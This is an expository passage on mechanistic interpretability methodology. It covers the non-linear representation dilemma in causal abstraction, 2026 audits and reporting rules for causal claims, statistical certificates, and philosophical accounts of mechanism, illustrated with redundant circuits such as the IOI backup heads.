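Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the problem becomes much worse without a limit on the map. If the map can be any reversible function of each layer's state, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that satisfies five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
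- Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all inputs.
- At every layer, some hidden state can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps whose values come from running other inputs. The second and third assumptions suggest why it holds. If every input produces a different hidden state, those states contain enough information to work out what the algorithm would answer after a swap. If some hidden state makes the network give that answer, a sufficiently complicated map can send the swapped state to it. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

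The adding network with neurons for $a+b$ and $c$ doesn't satisfy the second assumption, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) give the same hidden state. Real transformers satisfy it more easily. Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers almost surely give different inputs different hidden states, if one ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained such maps. In one task, a small network was given two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, two plausible algorithms fitted the network's early layers much better than its third layer. With non-linear maps, they fitted almost perfectly in every layer, which removed the apparent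 evidence about where the network computes each step. The fit of a third algorithm, which copies the first vector, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear map wasn't powerful enough to fit this algorithm.

They also tested IOI in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps gave a perfect IIA for randomly initialised models of every size, although these models can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly as the model improved.

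### Limits on the map

Allowing only linear maps does not fully solve this problem. Sutter and colleagues think the restriction is reasonable when there is independent evidence that the model stores the relevant information linearly. But other research has found that models store some information non-linearly, and a linear map could miss it. Linear maps can also overstate how well an algorithm fits. In the IOI experiments, the IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task. In the adding network, two algorithms both fit perfectly with linear maps.

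Another reply is that a map should work on cases it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the IOI maps on different sets of names, IIA was low. The maps had worked on new sentences in the main experiments, so an ordinary train-test split wasn't strict enough to reveal the problem.

Researchers could also report how IIA changes as the map becomes more complex. A similar debate took place over probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from a network's internal states. A powerful probe can learn to predict the property even if the network doesn't use it. Researchers proposed control tasks and measures of probe complexity but never settled how powerful a probe should be, according to Sutter and colleagues.

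Méloux and colleagues suggest using more of the original theory of causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for all the network's states. Researchers who leave a component out would then need causal evidence that it doesn't matter. This connects the choice of algorithm to the problem of completeness, since an algorithm may fit a few chosen directions without describing what the rest of the network does.

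### Tests that narrow the candidates

When the explanation is an algorithm, held-out interventions are the most direct check on a flexible map between the algorithm and the network. Researchers can keep some names, values or combinations of variables out of training, then test whether the algorithm still predicts the effect of swapping them. Repeating the whole procedure on a randomly initialised network also helps. If the score there is just as high, a high score on the trained network isn't evidence that it learned the algorithm.

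Joint interventions test whether several proposed variables are separate. In the second adding network, swapping $a+b$ while holding $a-b$ and $c$ constant changes $b$ from 2 to 5, so $b+c$ changes from 5 to 8. Each sum passes the test on its own, but the network can't be storing the two sums as independent variables. Joint interventions alone aren't enough if the map is unrestricted. Sutter and colleagues included them when training their maps, and the theorem covers them too.

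Researchers can require a circuit to match the model's full output distribution instead of only the right answer, test it on a wider range of inputs, and run the model with only the selected edges intact. They can also test for completeness, a stronger standard, by checking that the circuit and the full model respond alike when the same components are ablated together.

None of these tests can distinguish $A$ from $B$ if they are exact duplicates. A circuit that contains only one of them is incomplete, whether or not an explanation has to be unique. The accurate description is that the behaviour needs $C$ and either $A$ or $B$.

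## Audits of published papers and proposed reporting rules

A circuit can get a perfect faithfulness score even when the same model contains another, equally good circuit. A perfect score is therefore not enough to call a circuit "the mechanism". In 2026, two groups of researchers checked how well published papers support their causal claims, and several groups proposed rules for reporting such claims.

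### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, distinguish validation, which describes what changed when researchers intervened, from identification, which explains why that change supports one proposed mechanism and not another. Identification depends on conditions, called identification assumptions, that must hold for the measurement to support the causal claim.

In the network where $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable sources and $C$ reads them, the circuit $\{A, C\}$ is perfectly faithful. This validates the claim that $A$ and $C$ are enough. The claim that the model depends on $A$ also requires that nothing else supplies the same information. $B$ does supply it, but the faithfulness score would be the same if it didn't.

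Lin and Liu also give an example from work on sparse autoencoders, where researchers attributed behaviour to individual features without stating the assumption that these features were the model's own basic units. Leask and colleagues later found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, which is evidence against the assumption.

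The proposed remedy comes from econometrics, where authors who claim a causal effect are expected to state their assumptions. Lin and Liu acknowledge that this norm hasn't ended disputes among economists. It does let critics challenge a stated assumption instead of working out what the authors must have assumed.

### Ten papers in full and thirty abstracts

Lin and Liu audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. One coder read each paper and answered four questions. Two other coders answered the same questions for 30 papers, using only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and research area. The last column gives their agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

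| Question | Result for the ten papers | Kappa for the 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 explicitly, 8 by implication, none with its basis stated | 0.56 |
| Does the paper state its identification assumptions? | None in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all | 0.26 |
| Does it test whether the claim could be false? | None fully, 3 partly, 7 not at all | 0.52 |
| Does it use a validation score in place of identification? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no | 0.43 |

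Both papers that clearly separated validation from identification were mainly about flaws in existing methods. One was Makelov and colleagues' paper on the subspace patching illusion.

Lin and Liu also found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of the 30 papers, and they treat this as their most robust result. But the coder read only ten of the papers in full, and an abstract can't show whether the main text has such a section. The evidence therefore comes almost entirely from those ten. Six of them discussed some of their assumptions elsewhere, so the result is as much about format as about whether papers disclose their assumptions.

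The other main count, the number of papers that use a validation score in place of identification, depends heavily on how the papers were coded. When the two coders disagreed, using the more lenient label gave 19 papers out of 30, and using the stricter one gave 26. By the lenient count, all six papers on sparse autoencoders made this substitution, but only two of the seven on activation patching did.

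Some of the judgements on the ten papers are also open to dispute. Lin and Liu rate the indirect object identification (IOI) paper by Wang and colleagues as having no test that could count against its claim. But Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would show the circuit was incomplete, and reported the large gaps they found. Lin and Liu also write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads, although the published circuit has 26.

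### Pearl's three levels

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, compare the strength of a claim with the strength of its evidence. They use Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, which has three levels. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

1. **Association.** Do certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses?
2. **Intervention.** If researchers change those activations, does the model refuse more or less often?
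3. **Counterfactual.** On one particular prompt, where the model complied with a harmful request, would it have refused if the activations had been different?

Evidence at one level doesn't in general support a claim at a higher one. For example, a probe that predicts refusal from activations is evidence that the two are associated, but it doesn't show that the activations cause refusal, because an earlier layer could influence both.

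The third level is easier to reach with networks than with patients, because researchers can run a network on the same prompt twice and change only one activation. Joshi and colleagues classify patching on a single prompt as counterfactual evidence and the average effect of patching across prompts as interventional evidence. They do not settle exactly when patching answers a counterfactual question, because that depends on what the experimenter holds fixed.

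### A pilot study of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers and assigned a level to each claim's method and a level to its wording. Wording such as "Ablating these heads degrades performance" is at level 2, and "The model encodes X" and "the circuit" are at level 3. A claim has a gap if its wording is at a higher level than its method.

Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding of the claims, with human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims from a fixed prompt. The researchers checked 43 claims against the original papers and corrected 16% of them, mostly for errors about where the claim appeared in the paper.

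Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) had a gap. In 76 cases the gap was one level, typically a patching result described as "the circuit" or as what a component "encodes". In the other 23 it was two levels, such as a probing result described as what the model "encodes". Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%. The rate was about 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the gaps.

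The 53.5% figure depends on how the claims are coded. Removing 12 claims whose gap came only from a definite article or a conventional verb lowered it to 47.0%. Across the seven models, the rate ranged from 34% to 66%. Opus 4.5 itself found a gap in only 42% of claims when it worked from the fixed prompt. Agreement on the level of the wording, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa), was 0.56, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance.

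The coding also confuses claiming too high a level of evidence with failing to rule out alternatives. It counts "the circuit" as counterfactual language because the phrase implies that no other circuit would do. But Joshi and colleagues explain elsewhere that the step from "a circuit" to "the circuit" is a failure to rule out alternatives, not a difference in level. A counterfactual experiment on every prompt could still leave two equally good circuits. The coding rules also place the word "encodes" at the third level, while the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors places it at the first. If an author followed the checklist and used "encodes" to describe a probing result, the coders could still record a two-level gap.

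### What the audits cannot show

Neither audit used a random sample, so neither can estimate how common these problems are in the field. Joshi and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 63%, but it accounts only for chance variation among papers like those they chose, not for bias in how they chose them.

Both audits examine wording and disclosure, and a carelessly worded claim can still be true. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a paper that used strong language about a learned algorithm and whose findings several groups have replicated. They ask readers not to cite the gap rate as evidence that interpretability results are untrustworthy. Neither audit checked for interactions between components, so the results don't show how many published claims would have changed if the authors had measured those interactions.

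Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, went further by running the code. Their AI agent, built on Claude Code, checked 30 interpretability projects, 10 with human-written code and 20 produced by AI research agents. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion the results didn't support.

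Those rates overstate how serious the problems were. Each project was checked against a long list and failed an item if any of three automated runs failed it, and many failures were missing packages or mismatched array sizes. Others were more serious. In one AI-produced project, the reported correlation between a circuit and the model was 0.66, but the replication gave 0.72. The research agent had evaluated only a subset of the examples. Human reviewers spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project and found 87 problems. The checking agent missed 20 of those but found 51 that the reviewers had missed.

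Rerunning the code can reveal a wrong number but not a missing joint ablation, because a single-component score can replicate perfectly and still depend on the state of other components.

### The disclosure rule applied to the IOI circuit

Lin and Liu propose that authors who make a causal claim should do five things:

1. State in the abstract that the claim is causal.
2. Name the identification strategy, meaning the kind of experiment and reasoning that supports the claim.
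3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. Test each core assumption, show how the result changes if it fails, or describe a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusion changes if key assumptions fail.

The claim "these 26 heads perform IOI" is causal because of the word "perform". The strategy is to find the heads by path patching and then check them by ablating all the others. Lin and Liu list the first three assumptions below for this claim, and the fourth is added here to cover interaction.

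| Assumption | Evidence | Consequence for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit contains every head that contributes | Removing certain sets of heads affects the circuit and the full model very differently | The 26 heads do much of the task, but not all of it |
| Patching doesn't activate parallel pathways | Some heads contribute more after the name movers are ablated | A head with a small effect on its own may still matter |
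| The logit difference captures the behaviour | It compares the two names but ignores the general tendency to output a name | The claim covers only the choice between the names |
| The effect of the other heads doesn't depend on the circuit | The other 118 heads favour the right name when the circuit is intact and the wrong one when it is ablated | No single score describes how much the circuit contributes |

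These results support a narrower claim. On these sentence templates, with the MLP layers left in place, 26 heads in GPT-2 small preserve 87% of the average preference for the correct name when the other heads are set to their mean values, and 61% when the other heads are set to their values on a matched sentence with unrelated names. Other heads also contribute, and whether they help depends on whether the 26 are intact.

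The rule would reveal an interaction only if the authors thought to list its absence as an assumption. Some authors have stated this assumption. In a 2020 study of gender bias in language models, Vig and colleagues explicitly assumed no interaction after finding that the two directions of patching gave similar results. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the prompts differed by only one pronoun, which keeps interactions small. The same assumption is unsafe for prompts that differ more.

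### Stating exactly what a study measures

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify an estimand, an intervention class and an equivalence class. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if they could compute it exactly. The intervention class is the set of changes to the network that the claim covers. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. For the network with two interchangeable sources, a faithfulness test leaves $\{A, C\}$ and $\{B, C\}$ in the same equivalence class, so an accurate report would name both.

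Stating an estimand precisely can make an interaction easier to notice, though it doesn't measure the interaction. "The effect of patching L9H9" could mean a drop of 0.29 in the logit difference when the rest of the model is clean, or a rise of 2.58 when the rest is corrupted. An author who writes out the full estimand has to choose between them, and a reader can then ask for the other. But the sample answer in Joshi and colleagues' checklist, "logit difference change when patching MLP outputs", doesn't give the direction of patching, so an author who copied it would leave the ambiguity in place.

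### Statistical certificates

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses uncertainty in the measurement itself. Researchers declare which inputs and interventions the claim covers, choose a score between 0 and 1, and estimate its average. They then report a range for that average. If the number of tests $n$ is fixed in advance, the simplest range extends $\varepsilon$ either side of the estimate with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

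$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

A 95% range of ±0.05 therefore needs 738 tests.

This guarantee fails if researchers keep checking the result and stop when it looks good. Asiaee's main tool is a confidence sequence, a series of ranges that all contain the true average with the stated probability, however often researchers check. A version that narrows faster when the scores vary little needed 102 tests to certify that a 13-head IOI circuit recovers at least 90% of the normal logit difference, while a simpler version needed 1,875.

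A circuit of only three name movers received the same certificate after 110 tests. Its estimated recovery was 96.4%, slightly below the 13-head circuit's 97.2%. Denoising should produce this result because the saved values of the name movers already include what earlier heads passed to them. The certificate is correct about recovery, but it does not show which other heads the three depend on. The score also counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, which hides overshoot.

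The result can depend heavily on which interventions are declared. Asiaee tested a simplified version of an image classifier that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. When each of the 256 had a 10% chance of taking its value from another image, the simplified network matched the original on 99% of tests. When the chance was 50%, it matched on 69%. A certificate for mild interventions therefore doesn't extend to those that change many components at once.

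The method could put a reliable range around a chosen interaction, scored as the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the single effects, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It would not reveal an interaction that nobody had chosen to measure. Asiaee states that the method solves the problem of estimation, not identification.

### Five dimensions of evaluation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, propose that researchers report results on five dimensions:

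- **Attribution faithfulness:** whether importance scores match the effects of interventions
- **Completeness:** how much of the behaviour the chosen components account for
- **Stability:** whether the findings survive new random seeds, settings and paraphrases
- **Causal validity:** whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour
- **Human interpretability:** whether the explanation helps people predict or correct the model

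Two of these could expose interactions. One proposed measure of attribution faithfulness is the average difference between predicted and measured effects. In the network with $A$, $B$ and $C$, single ablations give $A$ and $B$ scores of 0, so adding the scores predicts an effect of 0 for ablating both. The measured effect is 6, so the prediction is off by 6. But Barez and colleagues don't require researchers to predict the effects of sets by adding single scores. Their other measure, correlation, might not reveal the problem, because predictions that are always half the true effect still correlate perfectly with it.

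The scores for causal validity apply to whole sets of components. In the notation used for circuits, they are

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{F(M \setminus C)}{F(M)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{F(C)}{F(M)}$$

When the fully ablated model scores 0, the two scores are equal if the effects of the circuit and the rest of the model add, so a difference between the scores is a sign of interaction across the circuit's boundary. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' re-analysis of the IOI circuit, the scores would be about 1.29 and 0.61, taking the fully ablated model's score as 0. The difference of 0.68 is the interaction of 2.52 divided by the full drop of 3.68. Barez and colleagues don't suggest this comparison, but readers can make it when a paper reports both scores with the same replacement values.

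Necessity and sufficiency scores can't detect every interaction. The circuit $\{A, C\}$ scores 1 on both because removing $C$ breaks the behaviour and $B$ isn't needed while $A$ works, so the scores don't show that $B$ could replace $A$.

### Shared guidelines and continuous review

The proposals so far concern what authors should report in a single paper. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) want researchers to keep checking a claim after publication. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in small networks. A third study later found that both were partly right but that their methods made the results hard to compare.

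One proposal is an online platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and small follow-up experiments that don't justify a paper. For example, a researcher retested the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing, recovered only fractions of the original logit difference, and reported this in a comment on a forum post. Users would turn lessons from these results into guidelines that anyone could challenge. Software would record which claims depend on which evidence and, when an assumption failed, warn users about every claim that relied on it.

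One of their sample guidelines recommends testing explanations under multiple ablations and different patterns of intervention, because networks can have redundant pathways. Researchers who followed it would probably find backup components, but it doesn't specify which sets of components to ablate or how to compare the effects of joint and single ablations.

Lan and colleagues also built a simple auditing tool, in which a language model reads a written explanation and looks for evidence on each item of a checklist. On a toy explanation of an IOI circuit, it found most of the required evidence but flagged that the authors had not tried several random starting points or explored ties, where a greedy search could remove either of two components. Exploring ties helps detect redundancy, since interchangeable components produce them. But the checklist has no item for joint effects, and the tool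 checks only whether the text provides evidence, not whether the experiments are sound.

### Objections and replies

Some researchers regard interpretability as engineering, where a method only needs to work. Lin and Liu reply that their rule applies only to papers that use causal language. An author can therefore avoid the rule by rewording a claim, even if the score supporting it still depends on other components. Joshi and colleagues make the stronger reply that success on one set of prompts may not carry over to others. If a paper states its assumptions, users know what to check before they rely on its method in a new setting.

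Another worry is that standards would come too early and restrict a young field. Lan and colleagues answer that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that general methods such as activation patching are likely to last. The risk also depends on the kind of rule. Requiring zero ablation would have become outdated as the field moved from zeros to means, resampling and optimised constants, but a rule that papers state their replacement value would have been useful throughout.

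Authors may also treat disclosure as a formality. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions from boilerplate, and Lan and colleagues insist that passing a checklist should never count as proof. Neither reply solves the problem, since reviewers who lack time to run the code may also lack time to judge a list of assumptions. One reason to ask for the measured joint effect as well as a statement about interactions is that a number is harder to fake.

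The researchers proposing these rules concede cost more readily than any other objection. Barez and colleagues write that evaluating all five dimensions could be prohibitively expensive in large studies, especially with human participants, and that many thresholds would be arbitrary. Lan and colleagues' platform also needs a community of active users, which it doesn't yet have. A basic check for interaction takes far fewer resources. Researchers who have ablated each head in a circuit alone need only one more run over the same prompts, with all the heads ablated together, to compare the joint effect with the sum of their separate effects.

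## Competing views of what a mechanistic explanation is

Comparing the effect of a joint ablation with the sum of the effects of single ablations shows how strongly components interact, but researchers disagree about what a strong interaction implies. It could mean that no division into parts will explain the network, or only that the explanation is missing a connection. Which interpretation is right depends on what a mechanistic explanation is supposed to provide.

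### Four uses of "mechanistic"

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most influence an image classifier. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, find that the term now has four uses:

- **Narrow technical:** research that explains a network through its causal mechanisms
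- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals
- **Narrow cultural:** work by the community that grew up around circuit research
- **Broad cultural:** any interpretability research, especially on language models

Only the narrow technical use sets a standard of evidence, because it requires a causal claim. Under the broad technical use, finding that two heads' activations always agree would count as mechanistic interpretability even if nobody had ablated either head.

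Such correlations can help find redundant components, as they did with the backup heads in GPT-2 small, but they don't show that one head would take over from another.

### Organised parts and activities

Philosophers of science studied the idea of a mechanism well before interpretability researchers adopted the word. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from start to finish. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules that diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors and change the next cell's voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and diffusing and binding are activities. The organisation includes where the entities are and the order in which the activities occur.

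The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) contrasts mechanisms with aggregates, whose properties are the sum of their parts' properties. A pile of bricks, for example, is an aggregate with respect to weight. On this account, non-additive effects don't undermine mechanistic explanation, since organised parts do things together that they can't do separately.

A stairwell light can be wired to two switches so that it is on when exactly one switch is up. If both start down, raising either one turns the light on, but raising both leaves it off. The effect of each switch depends on the position of the other, yet a wiring diagram fully explains how the light works.

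A redundant circuit needs the same kind of diagram. In the network where $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable sources and $C$ reads them, the logit difference is 6 if $C$ and at least one source are intact. The table shows what five accounts of $C$ predict:

| Account | Intact | $A$ ablated | $B$ ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ reads only $A$ | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| $C$ reads only $B$ | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
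| $C$ needs both | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $C$ needs either | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| $C$ needs neither | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Single ablations rule out the first three accounts but can't distinguish "either" from "neither". To support a claim of redundancy under Machamer and colleagues' definition, researchers would need the joint ablation and evidence of the activity that links each source to $C$. Patching the path from $A$ to $C$ could provide that evidence for $A$, but only while $B$ is ablated, because otherwise $B$ would hide the effect.

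### Nearly decomposable systems

Some philosophers also require the parts to be fairly independent, an idea that comes from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). *Complex systems* (2011) explains that a system is decomposable if its behaviour is the sum of what its parts do independently. It is nearly decomposable if the parts affect each other, but only slightly compared with the workings of the whole. In such a system, links within a part are stronger than links between parts.

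Simon supported the idea with a parable about two watchmakers who are often interrupted. One builds watches from stable subassemblies and loses only the unfinished subassembly when interrupted, while the other has to start the whole watch again. Simon argued that evolution favours nearly decomposable systems for similar reasons. The argument is weaker for neural networks, because training adjusts all the weights together and doesn't throw away unfinished work.

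The measurements on indirect object identification (IOI) show the opposite of the pattern that near-decomposability would lead one to expect, at least if researchers group heads by role. The damage from separate ablations nearly added up within the name movers and within the backups, but the two groups interacted strongly with each other. (Simon's idea concerns how strongly parts influence each other, which is related to whether damage adds up but isn't the same thing.)

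Someone who wanted nearly decomposable parts could merge the two groups into one part that copies names, with the redundancy inside it. But the name movers interact even more strongly with the negative heads, so the part would have to include those too, and it would soon be too large to explain much.

*Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that Simon's 1962 paper doesn't consider non-linear causes, which make it harder to separate the influences of connected subsystems. Simon did recognise that near-decomposability makes systems easier to understand. Scientists may therefore find nearly decomposable systems everywhere partly because they fail to understand systems that aren't nearly decomposable.

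The philosopher James Woodward requires a different kind of independence from Simon's. Researchers should be able to intervene on one part without changing the rules that govern the others. The stairwell light meets this condition because flipping one switch doesn't change how the other is wired. A transformer also meets it because overwriting a head's activation doesn't change any weights. Backup heads contribute more after an ablation because their input has changed, but they still compute the same function.

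So self-repair doesn't violate Woodward's condition, but it does violate any rule that gives a head a fixed contribution, such as "this head adds 0.1 to the logit difference". *Decomposing complexity* makes a related argument that near-decomposability is the wrong kind of modularity to apply to biochemical pathways.

### When explanation by parts does fail

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), Bechtel and Richardson describe how scientists look for mechanisms by decomposition and localisation. Decomposition divides a behaviour into simpler functions, and localisation assigns each function to a part of the system. Both are heuristics and can fail. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero argue that these two steps define mechanistic explanation and that some explanations in neuroscience follow neither. They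 conclude that philosophers must either broaden the idea of a mechanism or accept that it has counterexamples.

Many philosophers have broadened the concept of a mechanism. The widely used minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not require modularity and allows a mechanism's components to be spread out. Critics reply that such a loose concept is trivial.

An extended light example shows when even the loose version would fail. Suppose ten switches control a light in each of two buildings. In the first, the light is on when an odd number of switches are up. In the second, someone tossed a coin for each of the 1,024 combinations to decide whether the light is on. In both buildings, the effect of each switch depends on the others. The first light can be explained in one sentence, but the second almost certainly has no explanation much shorter than the full list of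 combinations.

Strong interactions therefore rule out explaining a model one part at a time, but explanation by parts fails only if no manageable rule describes how the parts combine. The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit seems to have a fairly manageable rule, since the separate effects of groups of attention heads plus a single interaction term explained most of the variation in held-out ablations. However, IOI is one well-studied circuit in one small model, and it may be unusually simple.

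In a third step, recomposition, researchers test whether they have found the rule by rebuilding the mechanism from their description and comparing it with the original. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a curve-detecting circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1, which spans five layers and has about 50,000 parameters. One of the researchers who analysed the circuit set the weights of a new network by hand, following the algorithm they had inferred, and the new network responded to images much as the original circuit did.

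Rebuilding a circuit is better evidence than listing important neurons because it requires the connections as well as the parts. If the circuit is redundant, however, a rebuilt network that contained only $A$ and $C$ would give the same answers as the original on ordinary inputs. The researchers would also have to ablate the original's sources, separately and together, and check that the rebuilt network responded in the same way to each ablation.

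### A complete path from input to output

Machamer and colleagues write that a complete description of a mechanism has no gaps between its first stage and its last. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, some recent work on causal interpretability makes completeness part of the definition, so that an explanation counts as mechanistic only if it traces a complete causal path from the model's input to its output.

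Induction heads fail this test. They help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding what followed earlier occurrences of "A". A complete explanation would also have to describe how the model detects that the sequence repeats, and how attending to the earlier "B" leads to the output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the definition excludes most early work in the field and that few researchers have adopted it. The published IOI circuit would probably also fail, because the MLP layers were left active but not explained.

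The definition can also be too lenient, because a description can be complete along one path and still omit every other path. For example, the path from the input through $A$ and $C$ to the output has no gaps, but it leaves out $B$. Researchers need the stronger of the two completeness tests to show that a description omits no paths.

People usually explain an event by its immediate causes. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite arguments that a full account of every path would be burdensome in a system with many possible paths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats completeness as a matter of degree, with the degree needed depending on the explanation's purpose. That view is reasonable as long as researchers say which paths they have left out.

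### Four conditions for a valid explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by four conditions that its explanations must meet:

- **Model-level.** The explanation concerns the network itself, leaving aside the tools, prompts and sampling methods around it.
- **Ontic.** It refers to real entities. "The aether pushed the bottle, which pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but there is no aether.
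- **Causal-mechanistic.** It gives a continuous chain of causes. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but doesn't explain step by step how they make the cube heavy.
- **Falsifiable.** It makes predictions that an experiment could contradict.

These conditions determine what kind of explanation something is, and a wrong explanation can meet them all. For example, the claim "$C$ reads only $A$" refers to real components, gives a causal chain and makes a testable prediction, but the prediction is false.

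Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose explanatory faithfulness as a test of whether an explanation is right. Ordinary faithfulness compares only outputs, whereas explanatory faithfulness also requires the explanation's intermediate values to match the network's activations at each layer. But matching activations on ordinary inputs doesn't settle how $C$ uses its sources, $A$ and $B$. If $A$ and $B$ always carry the same value on those inputs, "$C$ copies $A$" and "$C$ takes the larger of $A$ and $B$" predict the same activations.

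They also require activations to be genuine representations, and one of their criteria is that removing the information must harm the model's performance. Removing it from $A$ or $B$ alone does no harm, so neither would qualify. The criterion works only if researchers test the two together.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each network contains a single ideal explanation of its behaviour, which researchers try to recover. They adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were far from the truth. Likewise, if a researcher's explanation predicts a network's activations well at every layer, it is probably close to the ideal one. The argument gives some reason to trust successful explanations, but it doesn't establish that only one could succeed. For example, the two accounts of $C$ are equally successful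 until someone ablates $A$.

### Explanatory virtues

A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), addresses how to choose between explanations that meet the four conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect a list of virtues, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true:

| Virtue | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How probable the explanation makes the existing data |
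| Precision | How narrow its predictions are |
| Prior | How plausible it is given background knowledge |
| Descriptiveness, power | How well it accounts for observations one by one, in the actual data or in expectation |
| Co-explanation, unification | How much better it accounts for observations together than one by one, again in the actual data or in expectation |
| Consistency | Whether it avoids contradicting itself |
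| Simplicity | How few entities it needs, or how short it is |
| Fruitfulness | How well it predicts new data |
| Falsifiability | Whether it makes testable predictions |
| Hard to vary | Whether small changes would make it worse |
| Nomologicity | Whether it appeals to general laws |

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important for choosing between explanations. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small edit increases

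$$hv(E) = \log(\text{Acc}(E)) - k(E)$$

where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that the explanation gives the data and $k(E)$ is its complexity.

Whether an account that includes a backup scores higher on this measure depends on which experiments count as data. Suppose the logarithm is to base 2 and mentioning $B$ adds 8 bits of complexity. On runs of the intact model, the accounts with and without $B$ predict equally well, so the shorter one scores 8 bits higher. Now add one run with $A$ ablated. If the shorter account gives the observed result a probability of 1 in 1,024 and the longer one gives it a probability near 1, the shorter account loses 10 bits and ends up 2 bits behind. A preference for simplicity is therefore safe only if the data include the ablations that would reveal a backup.

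Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most enthusiastic about compact proofs, a method that turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about how well the model performs. A good explanation should give a tight guarantee with little computation. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

The method can also miss backup components. If $C$ takes the larger of two signals, a proof can show that $A$'s signal is always large enough and ignore the backup, $B$, because $B$ can't lower the maximum. The shortest proof of good performance would therefore leave $B$ out. It couldn't leave out a component that works against the right answer, because it would have to put an upper bound on the harm that component could do.

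Existing circuit explanations are strong on accuracy and falsifiability but weak on unification and general laws, mainly because researchers usually study one circuit at a time. Explaining several tasks with the same components could also help researchers deal with redundancy, since a head that is only a backup on one task may be a main contributor on another.

### More than one correct decomposition

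In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without treating any of these as the only real level. A neuron's firing can be a single step in one mechanism, and another mechanism, involving ion channels, can explain how it fires.

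Feature splitting occurs when a larger sparse autoencoder divides one feature into several narrower ones. Researchers often see this as a sign that they haven't found the true features. Williams and colleagues reply that different levels of detail may suit different purposes, and that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

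Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network has a single explanation of its own, but they accept that the best description of it depends on what the user already knows and wants to do. Someone who wants a rough way to steer a model needs less detail than someone who wants a safety guarantee.

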